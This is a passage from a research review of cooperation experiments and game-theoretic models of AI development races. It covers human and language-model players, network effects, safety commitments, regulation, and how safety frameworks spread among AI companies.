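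| Towards higher payoffs (Helbing and Yu) | Players can judge new places before moving and have empty squares to move to | Crowding is costly, in which case clustering can lower total welfare (Zhang and Zhao) |
| Towards cleaner places (Bara and colleagues) | The population is dense enough for cooperators to cluster | The population is too sparse for clusters |
| Short moves away from defectors (Wu and colleagues) | Players have many chances to leave before they copy | Copying comes too soon |
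| Long jumps away from defectors (Ichinose and colleagues) | Temptation is high and about 30% of squares are occupied | Temptation is mild, so that separation leaves some defectors out of reach |
| Out of groups with defectors (Kroumi) | Other migration is rare and cooperators leave early | Cooperators leave only when defectors are common |
| Random and compulsory, between groups (Sadhukhan and colleagues) | Some groups reward cooperators enough | No group offers a reward |

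## Do people and language-model agents behave as the spatial models assume?

Most of these models assume that players copy whoever is doing better. Researchers have tested this assumption with paid volunteers and, more recently, language models as the players.

### Volunteers on a board

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, followed Nowak and May's set-up as closely as they could. They placed 169 volunteers on a virtual 13-by-13 board. In each round, every volunteer chose either to cooperate with all eight neighbours or to defect against all of them. A cooperator earned 7 cents from each neighbour who cooperated, a defector earned 10 cents, and nobody earned anything from a neighbour who defected. After every round, the volunteers saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned.

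Cooperation began above 50% and fell to about 20% over roughly 25 rounds. It was also about 20% when the experimenters reshuffled everyone's position each round, so having fixed neighbours made no lasting difference. In simulations with the same board and payoffs, players who copied their best-scoring neighbour ended up either all defecting or nearly all cooperating.

More than 70% of the volunteers' choices were consistent with copying the best-scoring neighbour. But with only two choices, many matches would occur by chance, and Grujić and colleagues found about as many when they shuffled the volunteers' positions in the data. In questionnaires, nobody reported copying the best-scoring neighbour.

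Most volunteers responded to what their neighbours had done, in a pattern the researchers call "moody" conditional cooperation. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had also cooperated. People who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate when they had cooperative neighbours, and perhaps slightly less likely. In the first part of the experiment, 125 of the 169 volunteers followed this pattern. Another 41 defected always or most of the time, and only 3 cooperated always or most of the time.

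Arne Traulsen and colleagues had run a smaller experiment, described in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010). Groups of 16 students played 25 rounds with four neighbours each. In 15 groups the students kept their positions, and in 10 they moved to random positions every round. According to a commentary, *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), fixed neighbours had no significant effect on cooperation. The commentary attributes this to exploration, which is trying a different choice without having seen it succeed. Someone surrounded by cooperators may suddenly defect, which breaks up the cluster. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues reanalysed the choices of all 400 students in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012) and concluded that the way people change their behaviour does not promote cooperation in networks.

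The largest of these experiments, by Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues in 2012, also tested whether hubs increase cooperation. *Gender Differences in Cooperation* describes the participants as 1,229 final-year students from 42 high schools in the Spanish region of Aragón. On one network, 625 students had four neighbours each, and on the other, some students had many more neighbours than others. Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% on both, according to *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016). A companion paper, *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), explains why the shape of the network might not matter. In its model, a population with cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators in the proportions seen in experiments cooperates as much on very different networks as it does when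 well mixed.

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, likewise found no significant difference between five network shapes, each with 24 players who contributed to shared pools. Hubs may still matter, depending on who occupies them. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* studied a different game, in which participants bargained over how to divide money. Offers became fairer when the people who cared most about fairness held the best-connected positions.

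### What people do when they can see payoffs

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested copying directly. They had 144 people play 50 rounds on four-by-four boards. Some participants saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, while others saw only the choices. Those who saw the earnings tended to imitate neighbours who earned more, and this tendency grew with the difference in earnings.

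So people copy success to some extent, but this did not increase cooperation, which fell from about 50% to 30–40% in both versions. In a regression, seeing earnings reduced the odds of cooperating by about 28%. Defectors earned more than cooperators in this experiment, so a participant who copied success would usually have copied defection.

### Fixed networks that did sustain cooperation

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues argued that most earlier experiments had failed because their payoffs didn't satisfy the rule b/c > k, which requires the benefit-to-cost ratio to exceed the number of neighbours. Traulsen and colleagues had used a ratio of 3 with four neighbours, and Grujić, Fosco and colleagues had used the equivalent of 5.67 with eight.

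Rand and colleagues arranged people on rings. In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when the experimenters reshuffled positions. In the second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds, with ratios of 2, 4 or 6 and two, four or six neighbours (k). During the second half of the game, cooperation was stable where b/c exceeded k and kept falling otherwise. Clusters of cooperators formed only where b/c exceeded k, and in those games defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

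Players also explored less when b/c was greater than k. Among cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated, 5.1% switched to defection in a given round, compared with 14.1% when b/c was no greater than k. The high exploration in earlier experiments may therefore have been a sensible response to games in which cooperation wasn't worthwhile.

Grujić and Lenaerts chose their payoffs with this rule in mind. Their ratio was 5 and each player had four neighbours, so they expected 45–60% cooperation. They observed much less and took this as evidence against the rule.

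Population size could reconcile the two results. Both papers compare b/c with k, but Taylor and colleagues' formula for small populations gives a higher threshold.

| Experiment | Players in each network | Neighbours | b/c or equivalent | Threshold for that size | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | No higher than with reshuffling |
| Grujić, Fosco and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | 8.7 | Fell to about 20% |
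| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, even network | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.04 | Fell to about 35% |
| Rand and colleagues, Yale | about 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Stable |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Fell to 30–40% |

The corrected rule predicts Grujić and Lenaerts' result, because a ratio of 5 is too low with 16 players. Exploration raises the threshold further. Rand and colleagues calculate that if 5.1% of choices are exploratory, a player with four neighbours needs a ratio of 4.99 instead of 4, before any correction for size.

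The Spanish experiment remains an exception. Rand and colleagues point out that it ran each network only once and that high-school students may have experimented more than older participants. These doubts are reasonable but not enough to dismiss the result.

The rule's success in the ring experiments also doesn't prove that people copy successful neighbours. When b/c exceeds k, the benefit from one cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating. Rand and colleagues note that people would produce the same threshold if they simply kept cooperating as long as they weren't losing by it. A review, *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, lists further reasons why experimental results might differ from the models' predictions, including where the first cooperators are in the network and how quickly people learn from one another that they can gain by free-riding.

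### Changing partners and moving away

People cooperate more reliably when they can choose their partners. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, used a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 on networks where people had 3.25 neighbours on average. That ratio is too low to sustain cooperation on a fixed network. Cooperation also failed when participants could change their links only occasionally, but it stayed high when they could change them often. Participants cut links with defectors and formed new ones with cooperators, so defectors lost partners.

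*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* later found a similar but weaker effect. Cooperation fell from about 70% to 43% over 15 rounds on fixed networks. When participants received random suggestions about which links to make or break, cooperation ended at 57%.

Being able to change partners also alters how behaviour spreads. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, people on fairly fixed networks picked up both cooperation and defection from their neighbours. On networks that changed more, they picked up only defection. People there were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did, so cooperation didn't depend on spreading from neighbours.

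Physical movement was less useful. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move short distances on a board with empty squares and found no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because the cooperators at the edges grew tired of being exploited and stopped cooperating. In the simulations of Wu and colleagues, players who moved away from defectors built clusters that lasted. Those players changed their behaviour only by copying someone, so being exploited did not by itself make them stop cooperating.

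An AI developer is more like the people on the board than the people who could cut links. It can drop a supplier or a research partner, but it can't stop a careless rival from competing for its customers.

### An AI race in the laboratory

The experiments so far used abstract games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked participants to act as companies racing to develop a technology. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs.

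In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw what the other had done. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 points each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending each round, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

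A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the treatment's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Tied players faced the same kind of risk, but a player who finished behind faced none.

The rules imply the following average earnings in a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe |
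|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, two players do much better if both keep choosing Safe. But either can nearly double her earnings by choosing Unsafe once, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize and a single Unsafe choice adds little risk. At a maximum risk of 10%, the players have no reason to choose Safe, even if they could agree to do so.

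Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels. They chose it 64% of the time in a 10% treatment that the researchers added later, and this difference was statistically significant.

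They then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. The coefficients below come from regressions on 2,888 choices. A positive coefficient means a player was more likely to choose Unsafe.

| Circumstance | Coefficient | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent chose Unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 to 0.863 | 1.8 to 2.4 times as high |
| The player is one step further ahead, and both chose Safe in the previous round | −0.238 (p = 0.113) or −0.296 (p = 0.048) | 21% or 26% lower |
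| The player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.207 to 0.291 | 1.2 to 1.3 times as high |

The clearest finding is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. A player who otherwise had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would then have a 65–70% chance. But this may partly reflect lasting differences between pairs. In a separate regression that allowed some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others, the coefficient on the opponent's previous choice was only 0.282 (p = 0.057) for a player who had just chosen Safe.

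The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is statistically significant only when the regression includes the player's first choice. It also reverses for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, who became slightly more likely to choose Unsafe the further ahead they were. Players who are behind may also take risks for reasons other than fear. Under these rules, only winners and tied players can suffer a setback, so someone who expects to lose can choose Unsafe without worrying about one.

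Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the game, in which players copy strategies that earn more. When payoffs strongly influence copying, the model predicts a sudden drop in Unsafe play between the two higher levels of risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives its predictions as 99%, 98% and 2% Unsafe play for maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%. People showed no such drop. To fit their behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make copying much less sensitive to payoffs. At the best-fitting setting, a player who compares herself with someone earning 50 points more has a 62% chance of copying that person, compared with 50% if payoffs had no influence.

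### Language models in the same games

AI systems increasingly act on their own, so it matters whether they fit the spatial models any better than people do. Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the AI race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

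Each model played much more uniformly than the human participants. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven patterns of play and found all eleven among people. All of Claude Opus 5's races, and 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's, fell into just two patterns, both beginning with Safe choices by both players. The opponent's last choice best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, whereas the distance between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano and the level of risk mattered most for two of the Gemini models.

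In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which seemed to match the human response to falling behind. But when the prompt included a sentence describing the company's executive as very tolerant of risk, the order reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

A model may also make plausible choices without following the game. Pham and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model. It correctly recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Its choices in the race also changed depending on which of two arbitrary letters stood for Safe. The check doesn't show how well the seven newer models followed the game.

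Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) repeated Rand and colleagues' ring experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*. They told each model to pretend to be a human participant. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the payoffs and number of neighbours. GPT-4 cooperated more when b/c was high relative to k. But with two neighbours and a b/c of 6, it cooperated more in a well-mixed population than on a fixed ring, the opposite of what people did. Defectors earned more than cooperators in every condition, so clustering gave cooperators no clear advantage.

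Both models are now very old, and the instruction to imitate a person makes the result hard to apply to agents that pursue their own tasks. Still, this result and the race results together suggest that no single copying rule will describe AI agents in general. If the "members" of a market are deployed systems, their behaviour may depend more on which company built them and how it instructed them than on their neighbours.

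### From volunteers to companies

Laboratory games are a good way to test the rules of behaviour that models assume. Experimenters can hold payoffs constant, change one condition and repeat the game hundreds of times, which nobody can do with AI developers. The results give reason to doubt any prediction that depends on players reacting strongly to small differences in payoff. They also suggest that a careless rival can make people careless even if they have no particular taste for risk.

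In Sadhukhan and colleagues' model of the migration dilemma, a group's existing members respond only to what each behaviour earns, not to whether newcomers cooperate. Among real people, cooperative newcomers might encourage those who already cooperate, which would help a safety practice persist once some companies had adopted it. But moody conditional cooperators who are currently defecting would not respond, and they would have to adopt a new practice for it to spread. None of these experiments moved people between separate groups while rewarding cooperation in only some of them, so the model's main result remains untested on people.

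The AI race experiment is a particularly limited guide to how companies behave because it has only two players, so neither can be protected by a cluster of cooperators or copy a third player. Every participant also faced a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. A version in which people faced the same risks alone would help to isolate the effect of competition.

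The game's risks also differ from those of AI development. A setback destroys only the winner's earnings, while an accident with an advanced AI system could harm rivals and the public. Leaving aside its effect on the race, choosing Safe in a single round lowers a player's payoff by 1.4 points and raises the opponent's by only 0.4. Safe therefore mostly protects the player who chooses it, and people might behave differently if their carelessness endangered others.

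Companies also decide differently from someone playing for a £2 prize with two minutes to make each choice. Their executives can consult lawyers and safety staff, negotiate with rivals, or ask a government to impose binding rules on everyone. They have more time to think but far more to lose by falling behind, so it isn't obvious whether they would be more or less careful than the volunteers.

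## What do models of an AI race on a network predict?

Fernández Domingos and Han's race with volunteers closely resembles a game that theorists had already studied. Han, Pereira and colleagues devised the game in *To regulate or not* (2019) for a well-mixed population of developers. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues then simulated it on networks in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020). Their simulations are a rare direct test of whether network reciprocity could protect safety in an AI race.

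### The race game

Two developers race to be the first to dominate some field with AI. In every round, each plays either Safe, following safety precautions, or Unsafe, ignoring them. Cimpeanu and colleagues used the values below for a short race with a moderate risk of disaster.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of playing Safe for one round | 1 |
| s | Speed of an Unsafe developer (a Safe one has speed 1) | 1.5 |
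| b | Market income that the two developers share each round | 4 |
| B | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| W | Rounds a Safe developer needs to finish | 100 |
| p_r | Chance that a developer who always plays Unsafe has a disaster and loses everything | 0.5 |
| p_fo | Chance per round that others find out an Unsafe developer, who then earns nothing from the market | 0.5 |

Here b is the size of a market, not the benefit that a cooperator gives to another player.

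The paper gives formulas for the payoffs but doesn't work out this case. All payoffs are averages per round. Two Safe developers finish together, so each gets half the prize (50) and half the market (2), minus the safety cost (1), for a total of 51. An Unsafe developer facing a Safe one finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, which is worth 150 per round over that shorter time. Its market income of 1.2 brings the total to 151.2, and the 50% chance of a disaster halves this to 75.6. The Safe developer gets only its market income minus the safety cost, or 1.8. Two Unsafe developers get about 38 each.

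| | The other developer plays Safe | The other developer plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You play Safe** | R = 51 | S = 1.8 |
| **You play Unsafe** | T = 75.6 | P = 38.25 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a much harsher one than the game in the migration model. A Safe developer who meets an Unsafe one loses nearly all of the payoff it could have had, whereas a cooperator who met a defector in the migration model lost 0.1, a tenth of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

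Catching Unsafe developers hardly helps in a short race. Even if they were always found out (p_fo = 1), the four payoffs would be 75, 51, 37.5 and 3, which is still a prisoner's dilemma. An exposed developer loses its share of a market worth 4 per round but keeps the prize. Han and colleagues tried a version in which an exposed developer loses its market income in later rounds too, and the results for short races stayed the same. A penalty would have to reduce the prize or the speed advantage to make much difference.

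### When does racing win although safety is better?

The answer depends mainly on the risk of disaster, p_r, and the speed advantage, s. When the prize is much larger than the market income, one can ignore b and c. Mutual safety then pays B/2W and mutual racing pays (1 − p_r)sB/2W, so everyone does better with safety if

p_r > 1 − 1/s

To see which behaviour spreads, suppose half the developers play Safe and half play Unsafe. Safe has the higher average payoff if R + S > T + P, which becomes

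p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

Between these two limits, all the developers would be better off with safety, but they end up racing because they copy the more successful developers. With s = 1.5, the limits are 0.33 and 0.78.

The payoffs also imply a boundary inside this range, at 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the boundary and a stag hunt above it, where R is greater than T and a developer does best by matching its rival's choice. In the stag hunt, developers who trusted one another would have no reason to cut corners, but a mixed population still drifts towards racing because a developer does so badly when it is the only one playing Safe. Reassuring developers that their rivals will play Safe might be enough above the boundary, but below it something has to change the payoffs.

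Below p_r = 0.33, the model implies that everyone is better off racing, and Han and colleagues warn against regulation there. This conclusion depends on averaging payoffs per round, which makes a race that ends sooner count as more valuable. If payoffs were each developer's total winnings from a single race, two Unsafe developers would share the same prize as two Safe ones and would sometimes lose it, so racing could leave them better off only by saving the small safety cost. Counting per round makes sense if the winners can go straight on to another race, or if society gains from having the technology early.

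"Better for all" also refers only to developers. Han and colleagues tested disasters that also hurt the Safe rival and found little change in short races. That is unsurprising, since a Safe developer who has lost the race has only 1.8 left to lose. The payoffs don't include harm to the public. Including it would lower the risk at which safety becomes better overall but wouldn't change which strategies developers copy, so intervention would be needed over a wider range of risks.

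More competitors also widen the range. With five developers in a single race, its upper limit rises from 0.78 to 0.94. Under the formulas for larger races, with the other values unchanged, five Safe developers split the prize and earn about 20 each, while one that switches to Unsafe earns about 75. Compared with a two-developer race, the payoff for switching is almost the same, but the payoff for mutual safety is less than half as large.

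### Lattices and hubs

In Cimpeanu and colleagues' model, each developer is either always Safe or always Unsafe. It races separately against each of its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. A randomly chosen developer then compares its total with a random neighbour's, and is more likely to copy that neighbour's strategy if the neighbour's total is higher.

On a square lattice, where each developer has four neighbours, the outcome was almost the same as in a well-mixed population. A little safety survived near the top of the dilemma range, where the well-mixed population had none. Giving each developer eight neighbours made no real difference.

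The payoffs suggest why Safe clusters fail. In the worked example, a Safe developer on a straight border with an Unsafe cluster has three Safe neighbours and one Unsafe neighbour, and earns 155. The Unsafe developer opposite earns 190, so the Safe cluster shrinks. A Safe developer at the corner of a block has only two Safe neighbours, and would outscore the Unsafe developers next to it only if p_r were above about 0.72. Safety starts to win in a well-mixed population at close to that value anyway, which fits the small improvement in the simulations.

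Networks with hubs, meaning a few developers with many more links than the rest, did much better. Cimpeanu and colleagues grew networks of 1,000 developers by adding them one at a time and linking each newcomer to two existing developers, which gave developers about four neighbours on average. In one type, newcomers linked preferentially to developers who already had many links. In the other, they linked to both ends of an existing link, which creates triangles and therefore high clustering. Both types reduced Unsafe play over much of the dilemma range, the highly clustered type more so. Neither eliminated it, and hubs did not help at the lower risks within the range.

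The same mechanism protects cooperative hubs in other social dilemmas. With the payoffs above, a Safe hub with 20 Safe neighbours earns 1,020. An Unsafe hub earns more at first, but only 765 once its neighbours have copied it. A small Unsafe developer with four neighbours can earn at most about 302, so it tends to copy a successful Safe hub.

Most of this gain disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links. The Safe hub then scores 51, while an Unsafe developer with two Safe and two Unsafe neighbours scores 57.

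Whether to divide depends on what a link means. In the simulations, every link is a separate race with its own prize of 10,000, so a hub with 20 links can win 20 prizes. This could describe a large company that competes with different rivals in medicine, coding and robotics, but not a company with 20 rivals in one race for the most capable general-purpose model, where there is only one prize.

### What if a few hubs always play Safe?

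Regulators might only need to persuade the most influential developers. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this by making some developers always play Safe, starting with the best connected.

In short races with p_r at 0.5, safety rose sharply as the researchers made the hubs permanently Safe, rose less as they added developers with a medium number of links, and then levelled off. When they reversed the order within the best-connected 10%, the hubs still had the larger effect. At p_r = 0.1, a level that favours racing in the model, the same intervention reduced Unsafe play more gradually. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore see making the hubs Safe as a fairly cheap precaution when nobody knows the true risk.

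The number of permanently Safe hubs mattered more than their speed or payoffs. When only a tenth of the hubs were fixed as Safe, speeding them up improved safety only slightly. So did raising their payoffs so much that any neighbour comparing itself with them would copy them. Presumably the neighbours copied the rich Safe hub, but then lost their own races against Unsafe developers and switched back.

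In a well-mixed population, making 10% of developers permanently Safe had very little effect on the rest. A developer that cuts corners gets a payoff of 75.6 instead of 38 when its rival never does. If the leading AI companies all compete with one another, this result is more relevant to them than the result for hubs.

In long races, with W at one million rounds, the prize adds almost nothing to each round's income, so developers care mainly about the market. Placing a single permanently Safe developer at the largest hub was then usually enough to make all 1,000 developers play Safe.

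The payoff formulas already make Safe the better choice for each developer in these long races, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Cimpeanu and colleagues set the probability that an Unsafe developer is found out (p_fo) to 0.6, and they assumed that its Safe rival then gets the whole market for that round.

| Long race, p_fo = 0.6 | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_r = 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
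| p_r = 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

In both rows, a developer earns a higher payoff by playing Safe, whatever its rival does. In the second row, however, two Unsafe developers would earn more than two Safe ones. Individual incentives there favour safety even though developers would earn more together by taking risks, so the model implies that risk-taking should be encouraged. Hubs helped Unsafe play survive in long races, mostly where it raised developers' average payoff but occasionally where it didn't. Making one hub permanently Safe eliminated Unsafe play in both cases.

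The advice therefore depends on whether AI developers are in a short race or a long one. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, thought that AI able to do anything people do would probably take very long to build, which would make the race long. A company is in a short race if it expects to build such AI within a few years and expects it to be worth far more than its current products. With a prize B of 10,000 and a market benefit b of 4 per round, the prize and the market matter about equally when the race lasts 2,500 rounds (W). Leading AI developers already earn billions of dollars a quarter, so the market matters to them, and the prize does too if they believe it is real.

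### How well do these networks fit AI developers?

These simulations used 100 developers in well-mixed populations, 1,000 on networks with hubs and 1,024 on the lattice, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. A network of five companies can't have many small developers gathered around a few hubs, and earlier results on small populations suggest that clustering wouldn't protect safety among so few companies. The simulations may better fit the wider industry, where thousands of smaller companies build products and may copy the practices of a few large ones.

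Nobody measured the network, either. Cimpeanu and colleagues point to evidence that real networks of companies and researchers are very uneven, but acknowledge that they "cannot be sure" which network connects AI developers. They also assume that developers copy only those they race against. In the earlier models with two networks, cooperation was harder to sustain when the players someone competed with differed from the players they copied.

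Copying in the simulations is extremely sensitive to payoffs. When a developer compares itself with one that earns five points more, it copies that developer over 99% of the time. The model that best fitted the behaviour of volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's study was far less sensitive to payoffs. Points in the two games aren't directly comparable, but copying that is so much more random could weaken the sharp differences between networks.

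The simulated developers also can't respond to a rival's moves, but in short races this matters less than one might expect. Han and colleagues had included a conditional strategy, which plays Safe in the first round and then copies its rival's last move, and it did no better than always playing Safe. Such a strategy protects cooperation in many repeated games. In these races, though, one Safe round against an Unsafe rival puts a developer behind for good, and the rival takes the whole prize. By their formula, the conditional developer would earn about 1.5 in the worked example, slightly less than the 1.8 from always playing Safe.

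Fernández Domingos and Han added a strategy that plays Unsafe first, so it doesn't fall behind in the first round, and then copies its rival. In their model, it becomes the most common strategy at intermediate risk. This suggests that models that leave out conditional behaviour could miss some unsafe play as well as some safe play.

### Promises and punishments

A conditional strategy fails in a short race because the developer using it learns too late what its rival is doing. Developers could avoid this by agreeing to play Safe before the race starts. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which each pair of developers can make such an agreement. If both promise to play Safe, a developer that breaks the promise faces punishment. If either refuses, both can race without penalty.

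The most successful strategy in much of the dilemma range is to promise to play Safe, keep the promise if the other developer also makes it, race otherwise, and punish developers who break the promise. With the payoffs above, two developers using this strategy earn 51 each, minus a small amount for making the agreement. If one of them meets a developer that openly races, each earns about 38, exactly what the racer would get against another racer. The first developer to adopt this strategy therefore gives up little or nothing, whereas the first to play Safe unconditionally gets 1.8.

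Punishment has to slow the cheat more than the punisher. In one version, the punisher slows itself by 0.3 to slow the cheat by 1. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the cheat at 0.5, so the cheat loses the race. When both slow by 1, the punisher stops completely while the cheat still moves at 0.5, and some cheats survive. Results are similar when an outside institution punishes the cheats.

Promises also avoid suppressing racing where the risk is low and all the developers would be better off racing. When developers can decline to promise, those in low-risk races openly do so, and nobody punishes them. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) had found that punishing everyone who plays Unsafe can suppress even these races. Rewarding Safe rivals by helping them go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or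 staff, did not have this drawback.

Anthropic's commitment to match its rivals' protections has a similar form, but it depends on every competitor with a highly capable model, while the simulated agreements involve only two developers at a time. In a five-way race, four companies could keep their promises to one another and still lose the prize to the fifth. If each promise depended on all five taking part, one refusal would release the other four from their promises. Han and colleagues leave agreements among larger groups to future work. They also assume that a developer knows when its partner has broken the agreement, which is hard to detect when much of the work is secret.

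### Regulators and users

The race models treat punishment as something a regulator either provides or doesn't. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model regulators who also respond to incentives, along with users who decide whether to trust an AI system. A developer gains from complying with safety rules if

(share of users who trust) × (share of regulators who enforce) × penalty > cost of safety

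This resembles the averaging rule in the migration model, where a reward, averaged over all groups, must exceed the cost of cooperating. The paper mainly uses a penalty of 1.5 and a safety cost of 0.5. At those values, a third of regulators must enforce the rules even if every user trusts the system.

In the basic version of the model, regulators stop enforcing safety rules because enforcement costs money and they get the same funding without it. Developers then stop complying, however large the penalty. Paying regulators for each unsafe developer they catch can produce a cycle in which enforcement makes developers comply, regulators have nobody left to catch and stop enforcing, and unsafe development returns. In the model, it works better if users trust AI only where regulators have a good record, because a lax regulator then loses its funding. This worked when enforcement cost 0.5 but not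 when it cost 5, which was more than the regulator's funding of 4.

Users need some way to learn which regulators are effective. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who investigate and report on developers or regulators. In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), users can check developers themselves over many rounds, but checking lowers their payoff. Trust here means checking less often. If nobody checks, an unsafe developer keeps its users and risks only the official penalty. If users check and leave, it earns one round's income instead of many.

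In the long run, the model typically ends with unsafe AI that few people use, unsafe AI that many people use, or safe AI that many people use. The third outcome requires penalties greater than the cost of safety, and checks easy enough that users still make them occasionally. Complete trust is dangerous because users stop checking, which removes one of the developers' reasons to make AI safe.

These later models replace a single race with a wider set of incentives, but they drop the network and most of the competition between developers. Alalawi and colleagues say their model doesn't fully capture the AI race. They suggest treating regulatory blocs as loosely connected "islands", with developers moving to places that suit them and regulators copying more successful regimes. Such a model would be much closer to the migration dilemma than any of the race models, and developers could move away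 from strict rules as well as carry safety practices with them.

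## Have safety practices spread between AI developers?

Alalawi and colleagues' "islands" are still only a suggestion, but AI developers have had three years to copy one another's safety practices. Published safety frameworks are the easiest practice to trace because they are dated and public.

### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. It was built on if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined them afterwards.

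METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine companies had published theirs in the ten months since the Seoul summit. The total was still twelve that December, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them all. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the signatories that had not published a framework by then: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing rules, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

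Laws now require some developers to publish a framework, so any count after the twelve is a poor measure of voluntary adoption. Most of the visible activity in 2026 has been revision of existing frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026.

### How alike are the frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. They calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best existing practice among the twelve on every criterion.

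| Area | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% | 22 |

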